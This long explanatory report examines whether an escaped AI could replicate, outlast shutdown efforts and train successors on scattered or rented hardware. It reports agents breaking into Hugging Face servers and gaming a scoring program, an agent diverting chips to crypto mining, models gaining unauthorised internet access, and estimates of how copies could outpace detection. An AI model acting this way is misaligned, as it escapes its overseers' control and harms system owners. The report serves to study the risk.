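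The researchers had prepared all these machines. Each had one easily exploited weakness and none of the firewalls, intrusion detection or other protection that a real company would normally have. Each stored login details where an intruder could use them, which is rare in practice. The agents also knew which machine to attack, and it had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such GPUs, which they did not test.

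### What agents have done on real systems

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training, called ROME, diverted some of its training chips to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. They learned of it through security alerts from their cloud systems. ROME was making money with chips its developers had already provided, rather than buying more. Had it continued, the mining would have used up compute meant for its own training.

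OpenAI's models went much further in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent took control of a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, on 9 July. By 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. In all, they ran code on dozens of its servers. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring led to their discovery on 19 July.

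The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents searched outside systems for answers and for ways to satisfy the scoring program. They also used the Modal application as a base for later attacks.

The agents did not copy their weights to outside machines or look for replacement compute, and it is hard to tell whether they could have. They had more than enough access to install software, and some had begun to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. But the main model involved was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, and would need much more hardware than the single A100 that runs Qwen3.6-27B. If it needed anything like the 160 chips mentioned in the 2024 debate, the agents would have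 to find a cluster, move an enormous amount of data to it and displace whatever was already running there.

OpenAI might have caught the agents earlier. In late May, a team had seen one of them reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A lab can monitor its own models this way, but a cloud company cannot normally read the reasoning of a model that a customer or an intruder is running on its machines.

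Other companies' models have also reached real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access during evaluations, because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. AISI reported a further case in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave in ordinary use.

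Attackers have put agents on far more machines than any of these models reached. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in early 2026 an attack on a coding assistant called Cline installed OpenClaw, an AI agent program, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A large training run also uses thousands of machines, but few programmers' computers contain a chip that could run a large model, let alone train one. OpenClaw usually relies on a model that runs elsewhere.

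### New copies against shutdowns

The Palisade experiments give a rough idea of whether agents could meet the persistence condition described earlier. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the security firm Mandiant's figure for how long companies take to detect an intrusion, a median of 10 days. A copy could make 240 to 480 attempts in that time. At the success rates of 6 to 9% on later machines, it would need only 11 to 17 attempts, on average, to replace itself.

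On those numbers the agents would win easily, which suggests that the number of available targets matters more than speed. Each attempt in the calculation needs another server with suitable chips and weak defences. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-connected servers have such chips. Owners pay a lot for these servers and may notice quickly when they slow down. Moving more than 100 gigabytes of weights also leaves traces, although large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI.

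A training run is much more vulnerable to detection than a population of copies. Suppose an agent took over enough servers for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and each server had a 50% chance of being discovered in any 10-day period. After 47 days, the agent would still control only about 4% of them. It could save its progress and replace the servers it lost, but it would have to replace almost the whole cluster, and each discovery would help investigators find the rest.

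Police and technology companies have long fought a similar contest with botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In October 2020 Microsoft identified 69 servers that controlled TrickBot, a botnet criminals used to spread ransomware, and disabled 62 of them. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. TrickBot was left with eight of its 128 known servers, yet it was active again the following year.

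Other botnets have recovered from larger operations. Police in eight countries took control of Emotet's servers in January 2021, and the botnet returned that November. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners dismantled Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Microsoft saw new Qakbot activity by December. Both operations greatly reduced the networks within days but did not eliminate them, because many of the people behind the botnets were still free to rebuild.

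Self-replicating agents would be harder to stop than a botnet in one respect, because each copy can carry its own weights and act independently, whereas a botnet usually depends on a limited number of control servers. If the weights are public, somebody could also restart the agent after every copy was gone. But these agents need expensive chips, while botnet software runs on almost any computer. An agent could also have its savings seized. The $8.6 million seized in the Qakbot case would pay for almost four training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

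Governments would have few good options if an AI did spread very widely. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None is reliable, according to Deep News' summary, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). A pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet's design makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating the economy.

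Officials might also lose time working out who or what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

Vermeer's scenario begins with an AI that has already spread around the world and poses an immediate catastrophic threat. His findings support Wijk's 2024 argument that scattered copies could survive a determined effort to remove them, but they do not suggest that an AI could keep a training cluster. Once investigators identify a thousand chips in one building, they can go to its owner and have the power cut off. A hunted agent would therefore have better prospects if it could train on the scattered machines running its copies.

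## Whether scattered computers can train a model

An agent whose copies run on many separate servers could control a lot of chips without having a cluster. To train a model on them, it would have to use ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

In the usual method, every machine starts a step with the same weights and uses its own share of a batch of text to calculate how the weights should change. The machines then average their changes, so they all start the next step with the same weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update one another several times a second. Each update contains a number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Developers also split large models across chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results within each step.

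According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes, and internet connections carry tens of megabytes. Delays also grow, from microseconds to between ten and a few hundred milliseconds.

Take a model with 65 billion weights, the size of Ripple, stored at 2 bytes each. A full update is 130 gigabytes. Over a fast internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes:

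65 billion × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 1,040 seconds ≈ 17 minutes

If each step used 63 million tokens, as DeepSeek-V3's did, Ripple's 12 trillion tokens would take about 190,000 steps. Sending a full update after every step would take more than six years, though 1,500 H100s could finish the run in 90 days. Exchanging updates less often and making them smaller would both reduce the delay.

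| What each site sends | Size | Time per exchange | Sending time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full update after every step | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 6.3 years |
| A full update every 500 steps | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A compressed update every 30 steps | 1.8 GB | 14 seconds | 25 hours |
| A compressed update every 500 steps | 1.8 GB | 14 seconds | 1.5 hours |

The compressed rows use the settings from a real run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each site sends only the largest 1 in 64 of the numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It adds the rest to its next update, so little information is lost for good. The last row combines settings from two projects, and since each saving can reduce quality, they might not work as well together. Sites also have to receive updates, and if each one downloads from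 all the others, this takes longer as more sites join.

### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known way to exchange updates less often is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
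3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins from the result.

In symbols:

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_next = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θ_m is site m's weights after its H steps. The outer optimiser also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked much better than simply averaging the weights.

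DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million weights across eight sites, with 500 steps between exchanges, and reached a perplexity of 15.02. The usual method reached 15.30 with the same compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raising the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, and later work found a penalty that grows with the number of sites.

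Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate how much less efficient training becomes when it is spread across sites. Going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run on 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a run on one site to get the same result, and a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

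A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. This spreads out the traffic, but every site still has to keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and the others catch up later. With eight groups, the system matched the usual method on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, so the loss at eight sites may be smaller than Epoch AI's figure suggests, but the researchers did not test hundreds of sites.

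*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method between real data centres, training a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

### What each site has to hold

DiLoCo reduces traffic but not memory use, because every site needs a complete copy of the model and the extra numbers used in training. Wojdyla (2026) gives the usual requirement as 16 bytes per weight in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. A model with 65 billion weights therefore needs just over a terabyte, which would fill at least six B200s or thirteen H100s before counting working memory. Each site would need one server with eight B200s or two servers with eight H100s each.

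Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Each copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's experiments ran on one A100, but training all 27 billion weights needs about 430 gigabytes, or six A100s with 80 gigabytes each. One A100 of that size can hold the data structures for training a model of at most 5 billion weights. So an agent with hundreds of single-chip copies could not simply use DiLoCo to retrain the model it runs on.

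Agora, a system from the start-up Pluralis Research, gives each machine only a slice of the model. A batch of text passes through the slices in order, and the corrections pass back in reverse. Agora compresses the data sent between machines about a hundredfold so that internet connections can carry it. In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues reported a 40-day run in which 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights. The run got 63% as much training from each unit of compute as a cluster of H100s would have.

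Slicing may also suit larger models better, because the computation in each slice grows with the square of the model's width, while the data passed between slices grows only in proportion to the width. Links too slow for a small model could therefore be fast enough for a large one, although nobody has yet trained a very large model this way over the internet.

A group can train a model without fast links between its computers by taking turns. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes contributors who passed a small model from one rented GPU to the next, using about 90 H100-hours in total. The method doesn't scale because only one machine works at a time. A single eight-chip server would need about 47 years to complete Ripple's pretraining run.

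### The largest runs so far

The table lists four projects in which developers trained models over the internet. Its last column estimates training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, the rule of thumb from earlier.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Sites | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 |
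| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run on scattered computers. It used about a tenth of Ripple's pretraining compute and a thousandth of the compute in the largest known run of any kind. At the same price per FLOP as Ripple's run, it would have cost about $0.7 million in one data centre. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant's network, Templar, and earn rewards through a blockchain, so the project did not need to rent a cluster.

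Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size. But Covenant's figures are a little hard to reconcile. Each site could receive at most 500 megabits per second, and the run's compression settings imply updates of about 2 gigabytes each. Downloading 19 of them would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Even with ten-minute exchanges, though, the chips would have been training two-thirds of the time, so slow links would have made the run more expensive but still practical.

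The finished model is roughly as good as the best open models of 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and the Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2, about what you would get by guessing. Covenant's result shows that a large model can learn properly when trained over the internet, but not that the method can produce a model capable of AI research. The run was too small for that, and the pretrained model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

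Matching Ripple's pretraining run in the same 90 days would take about 280 sites, each with 16 H100s, enough to hold the model. This assumes that efficiency falls with the number of sites as Epoch AI's estimate implies. The sites would have about 4,500 chips in total, three times as many as the run would need in one building. Renting them would cost about $20 million instead of $6.6 million, before counting time lost to slow links. A well-funded start-up could rent a cluster instead, so it would have little reason to pay the difference. An AI that no one would rent a cluster to might accept the extra cost, but it would need 14 times as many sites as Covenant ever used at once.

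### How much further it could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem. The largest internet runs were about a thousandth the size of frontier runs, but they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

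Epoch AI used two earlier networks to judge whether that growth could last. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly the size of GPT-4's run and four times the size of Ripple's. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any known run.

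From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it did not expect internet runs to catch up with the frontier this decade. The lower figure seems more relevant to an outsider with little money, because Bitcoin's network grew by paying people to supply machines. Folding@home attracted volunteers, but it had a medical purpose that an AI seeking to improve itself would lack.

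Progress since then looks slower than the trend. Growing 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B is no larger than the top of Epoch AI's range from a year ago. One year is a short period for a field with so few runs, and a single well-funded project could bring growth back to the trend.

Frontier labs can use the same methods over much better connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run across a dozen large sites, thousands of kilometres apart, that would draw 10 gigawatts in total. Better long-distance training would help outsiders use scattered chips, but it would also let the labs carry out training runs too large for any one site to power.

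### Work that needs less communication

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread across scattered computers than pretraining is. A few machines update the weights, and the rest only need to run the model to attempt tasks. They send back text, perhaps a few dozen kilobytes per attempt, and occasionally receive new weights.

The copies making attempts can also keep working during a slow download of new weights, because developers often let them use weights that are two to five updates old. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which had 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines took part, and those making attempts used about four times as much compute as those doing the training. Running a model of that size takes about 64 gigabytes of memory, while training it takes about 512.

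This division of work suits an agent with many small machines. Hundreds of single-chip copies of Qwen3.6-27B could attempt programming tasks while one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips updated the weights. Nobody has shown an agent organising this for itself, and INTELLECT-2 had human developers. Training this way would work best on tasks that a computer can check. Magic's results also suggest that a model's pretraining limits how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

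Small experiments need even less communication, because separate experiments do not have to exchange anything until they finish. An outsider could test a hundred changes to a small model on a hundred unconnected servers almost as efficiently as in one data centre. A single eight-chip server would have been enough for many of the innovations on Barnett's list. Fast links therefore matter mostly for large tests and final pretraining runs, and much of the earlier research can be done on scattered computers.

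### Machines that fail or do not match

Chips fail often even in a well-run data centre. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. With the usual training method, one failure stops every machine until the developers replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. Scattered machines go offline more often, and their owners may not reconnect them.

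The newer methods cope surprisingly well with machines that come and go or run at different speeds. During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training could cope with some machines being ten times as fast as others. It suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. Agora still needs connections of at least 200 megabits per second, a minimum Avraham and colleagues set because exchanges failed more often at 100 and 50.

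Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so the average time between failures was less than a minute. Their system kept 88% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a version of the usual method that can continue on the remaining chips. They also combined two types of Google chip whose speeds differed by 18%, and deliberately added another 10% of variation. No chips sat idle, and the model learned about as well as it did when every group waited for the slowest. However, these experiments used Google's own hardware and staff, and most of the failures were simulated. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* still describes DiLoCo's exchanges as vulnerable to slow and failing machines.

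Covenant-72B was trained on machines that its developers did not control. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. An average of 24.4 were submitting updates at any time and 16.9 contributed in each round, so others were ready to replace those who left. An agent that kept losing servers to investigators would need a similar reserve. With DiLoCo, the run would lose little finished work each time, because every remaining site has a recent copy of the whole model. In a system like Agora, the run would stop if all the machines holding one slice of the model disappeared together.

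### What an observer could see

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls large data centres an attractive lever for regulation because governments can find them fairly easily and only a few organisations own one. A scattered run has no single building to find. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 15 American homes, which is unremarkable in a commercial data centre.

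The traffic would be more distinctive. With Covenant's settings, each site would send about 2 gigabytes and receive up to 37 in every round of roughly 20 minutes. Cloud companies handle transfers of that size every day, but the same machines would repeat them for weeks. The owner of a hijacked server would probably notice the loss of computing power before noticing the traffic. Because the sites have to exchange updates, investigators who found one could look for the others it communicated with.

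The existing systems also depend on shared services that someone could shut down. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an internet company, and Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines to its network. Both projects recruited openly and published their progress, so they don't show whether anyone could hide a run of this size.

Epoch AI points out that if governments enforce AI rules only through large data centres, decentralised projects can train some models beyond the reach of those rules. Covenant-72B shows that such a project can already train a model comparable to the leading open models of 2023. To stop a training run on Ripple's scale, a regulator would have to find enough of its several hundred sites, or the services connecting them, before the run finished.

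## Whether an outside AI could keep pace, and whether it would try

An AI that could pay for chips and train on them would still have to compete with the frontier labs. Some people think this competition would be enough to keep it weak. Whether it earns or steals its money, its success depends on how capable it is compared with other AIs, which can undercut its prices and fix the security flaws it would exploit. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become rich, but a business that relied on it today would lose its customers to anyone with a current model.

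The labs also have far more compute for running their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their AIs on 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. A lab could therefore do much more than an outsider with the same model.

People who worry about outside AIs reply that many things require only a fixed level of ability. A training run of 10^24 FLOP produces the same model whether or not a lab is doing a run a hundred times larger. Some harms depend little on who is ahead. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) thinks that AIs well short of superintelligence could pose dangers on the scale of nuclear war or a pandemic. As training methods improve, any given level of ability also takes less compute to reach.

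Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Rivals strongly affect whether an AI can earn or steal money, but have little effect on whether its training run works once it has paid for the chips. An outsider could therefore keep improving while falling further behind, until its income ran out.

### How fast it would have to grow

Suppose an outsider starts with a thousandth of a lab's compute. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that is about $107,000 a day, or $39 million a year, which is already more than Ripple cost to develop. If the lab's compute doubles every year, the outsider has to multiply its own by 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 to catch up within a year. That takes about 11 doublings:

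doubling time = 52 weeks ÷ log₂(2,000) ≈ 4.7 weeks

The outsider therefore has to double its compute about every five weeks. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, which means it doubles about every six months. If chip prices stayed the same, the outsider would match Reflection AI's reported spending after six months and be spending $214 million a day by the end of the year. Paying for that would take more than two million agents that each cleared $100 a day without driving down one another's prices.

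Better training methods complicate the comparison, because effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that efficiency triples each year, and shows how often the outsider would have to double its compute to catch up.

| What happens | To catch up in one year | To catch up in five years |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's compute doubles yearly and the outsider gets all its efficiency gains | Every 4.7 weeks | Every 17 weeks |
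| The lab's compute doubles yearly and the outsider gets no efficiency gains | Every 4.1 weeks | Every 11 weeks |
| The lab's compute quadruples yearly and the outsider gets all its efficiency gains | Every 4.3 weeks | Every 13 weeks |
| The lab adds no compute and the outsider gets all its efficiency gains | Every 5.2 weeks | Every 26 weeks |
| The lab stops improving and the outsider triples its own efficiency yearly | Every 6.2 weeks | Every 127 weeks |

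The lab's behaviour barely changes the answer over one year, because about ten of the doublings go towards closing the original gap. It matters a great deal over five years. If the lab stopped completely, the outsider could catch up in that time by doubling its compute about every two and a half years. But it would also have to triple its efficiency each year with nobody to copy, which would be very hard with so little compute for experiments.

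Leaks of the lab's methods can't close the gap by themselves, since the lab uses the same methods on more chips. They do much more to help an outsider reach a fixed level of ability. If every gain leaked and the outsider doubled its compute each year, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year. It would reach the lab's present level in just under four years, though the lab would still be a thousand times ahead. It would probably take longer, because some of the most valuable methods save less in smaller runs.

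The three-to-six-month gap between the best closed and open models suggests that a lot of knowledge leaks, or that followers rediscover it quickly. The labs try to prevent leaks. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

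### How fast the labs are moving

METR found that Anthropic's pace of improving its models has roughly doubled, based on eleven weeks of work at the company that included about fifteen interviews with staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

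Other analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Even so, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

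Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that training compute is growing at its usual rate, so doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to improve two to three times as fast as before. If research labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easiest ideas also run out sooner, she estimates that the speed-up needed today is around tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

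Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute a larger role. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli points out that a lab has every reason to buy more compute for experiments when AI makes its researchers more productive. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. His calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

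software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, an outsider with as much research labour as a lab but a thousandth of its research compute would progress at about 4.5% of the lab's speed. With a thousandth of both, it would progress at 0.1%. Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's research compute from the company's incentives, so his estimate does not overturn METR's. If he is right, though, the labs' acceleration depends more heavily on research compute, which outsiders lack.

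Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" by October, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Anthropic had seen such an acceleration, and the difference suggests that frontier-scale compute does not guarantee one. An outsider would still find it hard to catch up, because even a lab that improves at a steady rate has an enormous head start.

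On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

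An outsider a thousand times smaller would gain almost nothing from such a delay. If the lab in the example added no compute for six weeks, the doubling time the outsider needs would lengthen by less than half a day. Anthropic is also continuing its research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

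Amodei has also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Both delays are far shorter than the years an outsider would need. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement, and Wijk thought rogue AIs might become competitive in that situation.

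A slowdown could even make things harder for outsiders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says that one of the main purposes of the delay is to improve the security of the model's weights. Stealing those weights would be an outside AI's quickest way to catch up.

### Why it might not train a successor

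An AI that could afford to train a successor might still decide against it. Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI building a more capable AI faces the same danger as people who do so, because the successor's goals might conflict with its own and lead the successor to compete with it for resources or destroy it. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would behave, so his argument does not require an AI to have feelings.

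Salib argues that an AI may not avoid the problem by training its successor on the same objective that its own developers used, because an AI can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so each key the AI collected let it open another chest. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

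Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the original objective, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI couldn't copy its real goal into the successor either, because nobody yet knows how to find a goal among billions of weights.

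What an AI would do depends on three abilities: recognising the risk of improving itself, making the improvement, and ensuring that the improved version shares its aims. Salib expects AIs to gain these abilities in that order, because each seems to require the previous one and more besides. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would stop improving itself until it could ensure that an improved version shared its aims. In May 2024 he predicted that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

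Progress has since sped up, but people still decide what the labs train, so the speed-up is not a fair test of Salib's prediction. In *PostTrainBench* and *Recursive Self-Editing*, AIs trained or edited models as researchers had instructed. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the AIs were doing short, assigned tasks and had no known long-term aims that a successor could threaten.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues instead that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but argues that an AI doesn't benefit if its successor uses that ability to pursue different goals.

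A more specific reply is that an AI can become more capable without changing its weights, and so probably without changing its goals, by running more copies of itself, using faster chips or improving its scaffold. Salib answers that copies might compete if each one's goal refers to itself, such as bending as much metal as it can, and that large groups often behave in ways their members don't intend. He considers faster hardware less risky, but says getting it might involve building a chip factory, which people could notice. He adds that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities.

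These answers do not rule out modest improvements. An outside AI could rent faster chips without building a factory, and it could limit the danger from copies by giving each one a single task and deleting it afterwards. But Salib's argument is strongest for new weights, which the AI would probably need eventually. New weights are also the most expensive improvement, so an outside AI would have financial and strategic reasons to hesitate to train them.

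An AI in danger might still risk building a successor. If it expected investigators to shut it down, or newer models to destroy its income, it might prefer a successor that shared some of its aims to none. It could also test the successor before giving it money or access to other machines. An outside AI is more likely than most to face this danger, because the labs' progress would keep making it less competitive.

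Other AIs might not try to preserve their goals. If many agents were loose, the careless ones would tend to train successors first, however cautious the rest were. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by coordinating, for example by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human efforts to build better AI. This is the most speculative part of his argument. Scattered agents hiding from investigators would also struggle to find one another and check that the code they saw was genuine.

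Salib's argument does not apply to human-run outsiders, who can decide to train a new model regardless of the old one's preferences. If an AI learned to make successors that shared its aims, people would still not be safe, because those aims might conflict with their own. An AI inside a lab already has access to the lab's compute, so it might improve itself more effectively by staying than by leaving.

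### Independence from people

Even an AI that kept pace with the labs would depend on the people who make its chips, run the power stations and repair the machines. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that, with their factories, mines and robots, could keep growing in number without human labour, even if everyone died. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people.

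She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars, gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. He expects robots to remain too costly and unreliable for many jobs, and he points out that much of what chip-factory workers know is not written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there.

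Recursive self-improvement does not require this kind of independence. An AI could train one successor after another on rented chips while relying on human industry as much as any start-up does.
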